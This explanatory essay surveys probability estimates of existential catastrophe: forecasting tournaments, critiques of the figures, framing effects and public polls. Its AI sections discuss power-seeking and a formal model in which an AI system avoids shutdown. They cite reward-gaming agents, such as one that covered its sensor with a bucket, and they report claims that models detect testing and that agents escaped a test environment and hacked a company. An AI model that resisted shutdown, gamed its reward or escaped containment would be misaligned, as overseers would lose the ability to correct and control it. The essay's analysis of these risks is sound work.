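The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed much more about whether AI would kill 10% of humanity than about whether such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The superforecasters' medians imply that about 1 in 6 of these catastrophes would lead to extinction, and the AI experts' medians imply about 1 in 4. So the difficulty of killing people in remote places doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises also thought permanent disempowerment was unlikely,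 even though survivors in remote places would not prevent it.

Despite their low estimates, superforecasters still ranked AI among the top priorities for funding. When participants divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both groups gave AI the largest share. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, and they put AI second, after nuclear weapons. They may have thought nuclear weapons deserved more money overall but work on AI was more underfunded.

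### What the medians hide

The superforecasters disagreed widely about the probability of extinction from AI. Their median was 0.38%, but six of them answered exactly zero, and among the rest, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. By comparison, the AI experts' median was only eight times the superforecasters'. Most of the AI experts' answers fell between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, so the two groups overlapped considerably.

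The spread is wide even without the most extreme answers. Among participants who gave an answer above zero, 5% put the risk at about one in a million or less, and another 5% at about 37% or more.

A median doesn't show how far the other answers are from it. The superforecasters' median would have been 0.38% whether those above it had all answered 1% or all answered 50%. The difference matters to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

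The lowest answers are hard to defend as literal probabilities. Anyone who puts the risk at one in 100 billion must be almost certain they have made no mistake. Ord and colleagues found the same problem with very small calculated risks. People who answered zero may have meant that the risk was too small to worry about.

Medians for separate hazards don't add up to the median for total risk. The superforecasters' median estimates of extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural hazards sum to about 0.47%, less than half their 1% median for extinction from any cause. Some may have allowed for dangers the tournament didn't list. The gap can also arise when different people worry about different hazards, because a few high estimates for one hazard barely change its median.

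### Estimates since the tournament

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In May 2023 the organisers asked a few of the forecasters whether they wanted to change their answers, and most did not. But Alexander reports that the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and build up a record. Metaculus is popular with people who already worry about existential risk, so its higher figures may partly reflect who takes part.

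*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe on the same scale as in the tournament. The experts considered a slow scenario for 2030, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

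The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the risk of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The estimates for the risk by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one.

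*Introducing LEAP* reports that, early in the panel's work, experts on average gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow scenario 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle case is also between 2% and 10%, the overall estimate is roughly 4% to 8%, lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022. This calculation mixes averages with medians, and the panel includes a wider range of specialists than the tournament's AI experts, so it does not show that anyone has become less worried.

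The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for an AI catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the gap between them and the superforecasters has narrowed. Superforecasters do now expect AI to matter more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they most often predicted in 2025 that AI would be the technology of the decade, but by 2026 they most often predicted that it would be the technology of the century.

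Superforecasters also expect serious accidents. In the panel's ninth wave, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert. A forecaster can expect such an event and still think a catastrophe unlikely. Some on the panel expected early disasters to lead governments to impose protections before AI could kill 10% of humanity.

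## Why some critics reject the estimates

Some critics argue that the probabilities are too high, while others argue that nobody has enough evidence to give a probability, at least for AI. Some critics make both objections, but someone who rejects every figure can't consistently call 10% too high, because doing so implies that the evidence favours a lower figure.

### The case that the estimates are too high

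In his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad takes published estimates and looks for the argument behind each. He began with climate change, then turned to AI and biological risks. He holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that a high chance of existential catastrophe this century is such a claim.

Thorstad's case is easiest to check for climate change, where Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. Thorstad draws on *Climate change and longtermism*, a report by John Halstead. Halstead found that the chance of 6°C of warming under current policies, once thought to be above 10%, is now well below 1%. According to *Summary of John Halstead’s Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, 19 experts vetted the report, which puts the chance that climate change kills everyone very near zero. That conclusion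 still depends on how societies would cope with severe warming, a question Kemp and colleagues think researchers have neglected.

The evidence is thinner for engineered pandemics, where Ord's estimate is 1 in 30. Thorstad (2023) reviews Ord's support for it in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*. Ord describes pathogens that escaped from laboratories, but a thousand-page assessment that the US government commissioned in 2014 modelled at most 80 million deaths, about 1% of humanity. Ord also describes the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had 9,000 scientists, but leaves out an expert's conclusion that the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

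Ord's last example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people with nerve agents and tried to turn anthrax into a weapon. Thorstad denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, and adds that wanting to wouldn't show that such a group will ever be able to. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's extrapolation from past attacks and wars gives an extinction risk of only about 1 in 5,000 over a century.

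Commenters on the post replied that Ord's estimate covered many decades. Do-it-yourself biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and nobody can have evidence from 2085 yet. But vaccines and protective equipment will improve too. The reply is a good reason not to rely on the past, but it doesn't justify an estimate as high as 1 in 30.

### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concentrates on two of Carlsmith's premises: that safe AI will be much harder to build than dangerous AI (40%), and that some dangerous systems will seek power in highly damaging ways (65%). The usual arguments for both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad separates three claims that people often merge:

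1. Power would help AI systems achieve a wide range of goals.
2. Many AI systems would try to gain power.
3. They would try to gain so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Thorstad argues that people can want something useful without pursuing it at any cost. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people wouldn't want to rule the world, even if they expected to succeed.

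An AI system would therefore try to disempower humanity only if its goals were badly wrong. For example, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have a flawed goal that wasn't dangerous.

Researchers have examples of AI systems that learned the wrong goal. One system, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Another, rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering the plants. Thorstad answers that many of these systems were very simple, whereas language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

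That refusal is weak evidence, because an AI system could know what people want without caring about it, and one with dangerous goals would have a reason to give the same answer. Axios reported in September 2026 that AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously. Those incidents suggest that an AI system's understanding of right and wrong doesn't reliably control its behavior, though they fall far short of an attempt to disempower humanity.

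Some researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematics. In a model that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, an AI system can shut down, which leads to a single outcome, or stay on, which keeps many outcomes available. For most ways of shuffling the values that the system places on these outcomes, it can reach the outcome it values most only by staying on. The system therefore does better by avoiding shutdown under most possible goals.

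Thorstad objects that the number of possible goals is little evidence of which goals a system will have. He gives the example that he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

He also alters the model, replacing the shutdown outcome with a large network of harmless outcomes, such as counting sheep, which the system can never leave. The same mathematics now implies that most systems would count sheep forever. Either they would, and developers have an easy way to avoid the danger, or the count is a poor guide to behaviour. Counting possible goals is more informative if developers have little control over which goals a system learns, as Carlsmith thinks is the case now.

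In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith himself points out a related weakness, which is that the classic argument relies heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily, in many different ways. If they couldn't, they would have to weigh the possible gains against the risk of failure, and their choice would be harder to predict. But the comparison with a bank robbery is weaker if takeover is easy, because a system that could take control at almost no risk wouldn't need a strong desire for power. It would only need to care too little about what people would lose.

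Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments don't establish that AI systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale, but doesn't show that they won't. If Carlsmith cut his 65% to 6.5% in response, his overall estimate would fall from 5% to 0.5%, though Thorstad doesn't argue for any particular figure.

How far to cut an estimate depends on the probability a person starts from. Thorstad thinks most events have almost no chance of causing an existential catastrophe, with probabilities that can be as low as 10⁻¹⁰ or even 10⁻⁵⁰, so he wants a strong argument before accepting anything much higher. In a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he criticises the argument that even a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous. He thinks the 1% itself needs extensive support.

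His opponents reply that people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. They can also cite Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's argument that an estimate of a tiny probability is only as trustworthy as the reasoning behind it.

### Why the least understood hazards get the highest estimates

Thorstad also criticises how attention moves towards hazards that are difficult to examine. He calls this "regression to the inscrutable" and discusses it in the podcast interview *David Thorstad: evidence, uncertainty and existential risk*. Climate scientists can test their models against past temperatures, and their work has made extreme warming look less likely. Researchers have far less to test for engineered pandemics or AI. In his book, Ord describes AI as the most speculative of the major risks and also gives it the highest probability.

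This pattern can be reasonable. Suppose people initially give each of ten hazards a 10% chance of being real, and researchers can investigate nine of them thoroughly. On average, they will dismiss about eight. The tenth stays at 10% because nobody can investigate it, so it is reasonable to worry about it more than about the dismissed hazards. But the 10% is still only the original guess. If all nine turned out to be harmless, that would be only weak evidence that the guess was too high, because it would happen 39% of the time even if 10% was right.

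### The case against giving any number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) accept that people can in principle give probabilities for unique events. But they argue that a government needs to justify restricting people's freedom, and that a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with similar past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of accurate forecasts. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

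Forecasters calculate a base rate from a set of past cases, called a reference class. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these helps show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects such a count to give a very low probability of extinction, but one that applies only to current technology.

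A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as physics does for large asteroid impacts. For AI, some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates much weaker than the physics of asteroid impacts. The estimates also don't show whether people would lose control of such a system.

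Some critics think forecasters' track records are irrelevant to their estimates of extinction from AI. They imagine a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record is no reason to believe the prediction about aliens.

The results of the 2022 tournament fit this view. After months of discussion, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent AI, with no quantitative models behind it.

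Shendruk (2026) makes the same argument more bluntly in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Shortly after the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic wrote that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, Shendruk called such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign".

Some people who give these numbers agree with the critics. Geoffrey Hinton dismissed such figures as wild guesses and gut feelings in August 2026, while giving his own estimate of 10% to 20%. According to Axios, Yann LeCun also calls any figure a wild guess, but thinks doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

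Neither man is contradicting himself. Hinton can believe that nobody has a reliable method and still find that a probability of one in ten describes his view better than one in a million. His number is then evidence of what an experienced computer scientist thinks, and people have to decide how much weight to give that judgement.

### Why people give numbers anyway

Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute argues that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not they state them. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he cites congressional hearings on AI, where people act as if the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is.

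Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would otherwise cost $1 trillion. On cost alone, the measure is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is greater than 1 in 1,000. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower than that, even if no official mentions a probability.

This argument has limits. The government has committed itself only to a figure below 1 in 1,000. It may also have reasons for not imposing the measure that are unrelated to the odds, such as doubts about its right to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly of this kind.

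Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice still depends on judgements of probability. They tell governments not to restrict AI development, and say that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk. One reader replied that someone who can't estimate the risk can't be confident about what would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Someone more worried about catastrophe could put it on the companies building AI, and no forecast would settle who is right.

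People can also discover disagreements by giving numbers instead of labels. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said her views were techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this was about a thousand times too high for them to call techno-optimistic, which puts their limit at around 0.015%. If Khan had said only that she was an optimist, they might have assumed that she agreed with them.

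In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) also defends the use of probabilities in policy. Hickman, who works for Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people track who has predicted AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, but they don't think skill at making them carries over to forecasting extinction.

Karger also agrees with the critics in part, conceding that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable estimates of very small probabilities from people, and that a policymaker will find it hard to rely on an unexplained number from a group recruited online.

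### Ranges instead of single numbers

Someone who thinks a single number is too precise can give a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. For example, they might say the risk is between 1% and 10%, without treating any figure in that range as the best one.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends a related method that uses two quantities, Belief and Plausibility. Belief measures the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence that it won't.

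Imagine a six-sided die with three sides that nobody has seen. Of the other three, one has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three known sides has a star, but that answer doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

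Lohn applies this to the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's later project, who put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and 0.1%. The table shows how they could have had the same Belief. The probability is the evidence for extinction divided by all the evidence, for and against.

| Group | Evidence for extinction (Belief) | Evidence against | Unknown | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
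| Worried | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |

In this case the groups would agree about the evidence for extinction but not the evidence against it. But nobody asked them for these figures, and Lohn thinks their Beliefs probably did differ. The worried group was swayed by cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out a less intelligent one.

The method also gives widely varying answers when analysts combine opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both treat the remaining 85% and 80% as unknown, their combined Belief is 32%. If both treat the remainder as evidence against a catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming.

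Another approach is to say how likely each part of the range is. Bates did this in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, because the inputs were uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, and Bates thought the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%. Bates warns that averages are misleading when uncertainty is this wide. For a single decision, though, the average can be the right number to use. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50% should act as if the risk is about 5%, even though they think it is probably 0.1%.

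A range without such weights may not help anyone decide what to do. If the $1 trillion disaster has a chance of between one in a million and one in ten, the expected saving from preventing it is between $1 million and $100 billion, so the $1 billion measure could be a waste of money or a bargain. A government that always used the top of the range would pay for protection against every danger that nobody could rule out, while one that always used the bottom would ignore new dangers until the evidence arrived, possibly too late.

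Narrow ranges are much less of a problem. Estimates for impacts by asteroids over 5 km wide differ by only a factor of two, and few decisions would depend on which is correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend AI policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. Governments can adopt precautions that are cheap or have other benefits without deciding how large the risk is. They do have to judge its size before adopting an expensive policy such as halting AI development, which could be worth its cost if the risk is one in ten but a serious mistake if it is one in a million.

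## How campaigners and the public judge the hazards

Campaigners often call for expensive action against a hazard without estimating its probability. Their best argument is that a credible possibility of disaster is enough to justify a warning when the loss would be total. A family that smells gas leaves the house before anyone works out the chance of an explosion. People can learn from most disasters, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction.

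Simple arithmetic supports this argument up to a point. If extinction counts only as the loss of the eight billion people alive today, a precaution that does as much harm as 80,000 deaths is worth taking when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 100,000. Someone sure that it would lower the risk by between 0.1% and 5% doesn't need a more exact figure. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that reasonable uncertainty should leave at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years and that this is enough to take the danger seriously. One reader rejected both the probability and the conclusion.

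People still have to agree on which possibilities are credible, and Thorstad wants strong evidence before accepting even a 1% probability. The argument also gives little guidance when both courses of action could end in catastrophe, because people then have to compare the probabilities. Supporters of nuclear deterrence think disarmament could make a major war more likely. Some AI researchers keep building dangerous systems because they expect a less careful competitor to take the lead if they stop.

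### Nuclear disarmament and the Doomsday Clock

Nuclear campaigners can show more easily than other campaigners that a disaster is possible, because the weapons exist and the United States has used them on two cities. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, focuses on the consequences of a nuclear attack, arguing that no government or relief organisation could cope with the aftermath, so the only safe course is to get rid of the weapons.

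The best-known nuclear warning is the Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded in 1945 by scientists from the American atomic bomb project. The clock first appeared on the cover in 1947, with midnight representing catastrophe. The artist Martyl Langsdorf set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked good on the page.

The *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board, a panel of specialists in nuclear weapons, climate, biology and new technologies, now sets the Doomsday Clock. Its members discuss whether humanity is safer or in more danger than a year earlier, and consult a second board that includes Nobel laureates. In January 2026 they moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been.

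The setting is not a probability, because it doesn't refer to a fixed period and the panel has no formula for turning risk into minutes. In 1991, after the Cold War, the clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight, 12 times as far away as the current 85 seconds, but that doesn't mean the panel thinks the risk is now 12 times as high. During the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy thought the odds of war were at least one in three, the clock stayed at seven minutes because the crisis ended before the *Bulletin* could respond. The clock has also covered climate change since 2007, so it can move towards midnight even if nuclear war has not become more likely.

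### Climate campaigns that speak of extinction

Climate campaigners can draw on far more science than nuclear or AI campaigners, but some have made claims that go well beyond it. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the British protest group Extinction Rebellion, said in 2019 that climate change would kill six billion people this century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, expects deadlier heat, worse flooding and damage to harvests, but does not forecast human extinction or deaths on the scale Hallam described.

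The World Health Organization has estimated that climate change will cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. That is five million deaths over 20 years, less than a thousandth of Hallam's figure. The estimate covers only a few causes, such as malnutrition, malaria and heat, and leaves out the wars and failures of government that worry Kemp and colleagues. A campaigner can therefore reasonably say that severe warming could kill far more people than officially estimated, but Hallam's prediction that it will do so needs much stronger evidence.

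In these campaigns, "extinction" can also mean the loss of other species. Extinction Rebellion protests against that loss too, and a United Nations-backed assessment in 2019 found that about a million species were at risk. This is strong evidence of damage to nature, but it doesn't show that humans are among those species.

### AI campaigns and borrowed numbers

AI campaigners quote probabilities more often than the other two movements, and they usually take them from researchers. PauseAI, a group founded in 2023 that wants an international pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, publishes a list of p(doom) figures from well-known people. The list shows that many people who know AI well take the danger seriously, but it is a poor guide to how much they disagree, because the figures come from different years and refer to different events.

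In 2023 the researcher Paul Christiano gave three estimates, any of which could be listed as his p(doom). He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future within those ten years. None of the estimates is tied to a calendar date.

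Some advocates calculate a figure themselves. *The Basic Case For Doom* sets out four premises, ending with the claim that an AI system with the wrong goals would kill everyone or do something similarly bad, and asks readers whether any of them seems ridiculous. Someone who gives each premise a 50% chance and multiplies them gets about 6%. But "not ridiculous" covers a wide range of probabilities. At 30% for each premise the result is 0.8%, and at 70% it is 24%.

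### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said he was leaving the industry. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic for about three years. He wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

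Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. Coxon's post gave an earlier date but no probability. Combining the two statements into "10% by 2030" would exaggerate both, because a 10% risk over ten years, if constant from year to year, would be only about 4% by the end of this decade.

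Other researchers soon added their support:

- Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. That was his impression, not the result of a survey.
- Alex Turner, whose mathematical model of power-seeking Thorstad criticises, had left Google DeepMind in June. He said many researchers believed the systems they were building could kill everyone.
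- Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety group. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that he called this "ridiculously high".

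Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but thought AI could bring disaster in many ways, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026). His statement comes closest to the campaigners' argument that a credible possibility is enough.

The researchers gave several reasons for their concern. Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Christiano expected people to lose control permanently if they built superintelligence without better alignment, and said most people could then die. Coxon told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that companies in a race have to cut corners and that AI models can now detect when someone is testing them. He also pointed to recent cyber incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company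 Hugging Face.

These reasons support worrying about AI, but they don't explain why the probability should be 10% and not 2% or 40%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the industry may hear it as a failure rate that engineers have measured, and almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

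Others rejected the warnings. A senior Pentagon official dismissed them as a "doom loop" (Constantin, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, 2026). Yann LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). Some critics suspected that Anthropic was advertising the power of its products before selling shares to the public. Coxon replied that he had left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, though he still had a stake in OpenAI.

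The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman gives a more detailed objection. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that such achievements don't show that AI can keep improving itself without human help. He says existing systems improve particular parts of themselves within a framework that people designed. He compares this to the chemistry of life, where scientists have made many of a cell's components but have never assembled them into a working cell. He calls predictions that human-level AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible.

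Klainerman's argument is a good answer to the claim that runaway self-improvement is certain, but a weaker one to Hubinger, who gave a probability far below certainty. Some routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to design a pathogen, also don't require AI to improve itself.

### What the public fears most

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked British adults which causes of human extinction they think are most likely, letting them choose more than one. The table combines results from YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most likely cause of human extinction*, its 2022 polls, and a review by the research group Rethink Priorities (2024).

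| Date of British poll | Chose nuclear war | Chose climate change |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 38% | 31% |
| January 2022 | 43% | 42% |
| After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 | 61% | 41% |
| 2023 | 55% | 38% |

Before the invasion, climate change had become almost as common a choice as nuclear war. The share choosing nuclear war then rose by 18 percentage points while the shares for other causes hardly changed, so the invasion almost certainly caused the increase. In 2023 only 17% chose AI or robots. These percentages measure how many people consider a hazard one of the most likely causes of extinction, not how likely they think extinction is.

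Like the campaigners, many people want protection from dangers they consider unlikely. In a January 2022 YouGov survey, 72% of British adults wanted the government to plan for bees dying out, although only 16% thought this was among the most likely causes of human extinction.

From 7 to 11 April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult US citizens how concerned they were about nine possible causes of "the end of the human race on Earth". Nuclear weapons and world war each worried 66%, a pandemic 53%, climate change 52% and AI 46%. Concern is hard to convert into a probability, since someone can be very concerned about a 1% risk. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, which suggests that some worry about almost any disaster they are asked about.

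Asking for a probability gives different results. Rethink Priorities found that the median American respondent put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. The answer format can change such estimates considerably.

### Polls before and after the warnings

Three American polls from 2026 covered AI and human survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes one taken three months before Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll for Politico from the week after the resignation, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of September.

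| Date | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

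The questions are paraphrased from the reports, but they clearly differ too much to show whether opinion changed between June and September. If "likely" in June means the same as "almost certain" in September, the share fell from 27% to 17%. If "likely" covers both "almost certain" and "significant" risk, the share rose from 27% to 37%. The June poll also covered only registered voters.

Quinnipiac did repeat one question, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, 55% expected more harm, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. The warnings therefore seem to have had little effect on whether people expected AI to harm their own lives, but they could still have changed views about extinction.

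Over a longer period, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in its later poll among American liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Too much else happened between the polls to attribute the increase to the September warnings.

People who think AI is likely to cause extinction don't necessarily treat it as a political priority. In the June poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two. Support for a pause also varies with the options offered. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe. In the Politico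 poll, 48% preferred a pause to continued development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% wanted them only to slow down.

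## How wording and answer format change the estimates

As part of the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. The graduates first answered in percentages, and their median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' 6%. The institute later showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their estimates fell by almost six orders of magnitude.

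| Risk by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median in odds, after examples | Higher figure divided by lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 400 million lives, while a 1 in 15 million chance means an expected loss of about 530.

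### Percentages, odds and anchors

The institute had replaced percentages with odds and added ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Either change could have lowered the answers. People often see percentages in election forecasts and odds in lotteries, so "1 in X" may suggest a small probability even without examples. The examples could have caused anchoring, in which an estimate stays close to a number the person has just seen. People asked the same question twice may also assume that their first answer was wrong.

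Researchers could separate the effect of the odds format from that of the examples by dividing a new sample into four groups, which would answer in percentages or odds, with or without examples. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested keeping the odds format but using only examples of common events, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If people still gave odds of one in millions, the format would be the likely cause.

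A later check suggests the examples mattered. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the rarest one left. These people may have had no idea how unlikely extinction is, or they may have chosen the last item on the list to mean "very unlikely."

Wording and answer format can especially influence answers to extinction questions because the probability has no natural lower limit. titotal compares these questions with guessing the population of Tanzania. Anyone who knows that Tanzania isn't a microstate can narrow its population to a range of about five orders of magnitude, but a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

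Percentages can act as an anchor too, since many people consider only whole numbers. But that doesn't make the answers given as odds more accurate. If someone puts the risk of extinction at 1 in 15 million and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war by 2100 at just 1%, they must think that at most 1 in 150,000 such wars would kill everyone.

Katja Grace, who leads a large survey of AI researchers, gives other reasons for doubt in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to write a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave answers such as 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be failed attempts to write a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the others, though they had probably compared the risk with other rare events more often. This last point is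 weaker, because people who worry about AI are more likely to think about it.

### Whether experts are as easily moved

As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect for both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A smaller effect could still be very large. For example, a thousandfold reduction would turn the experts' 6% into 0.006%.

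There is some reason to think the format influenced the tournament's participants less. They answered in percentages but didn't limit themselves to whole numbers. For extinction from natural pathogens, the superforecasters' median was 0.0018% and the biosecurity experts' was 0.01%. However, the organisers had given participants earlier expert estimates where these existed, which may have anchored their answers.

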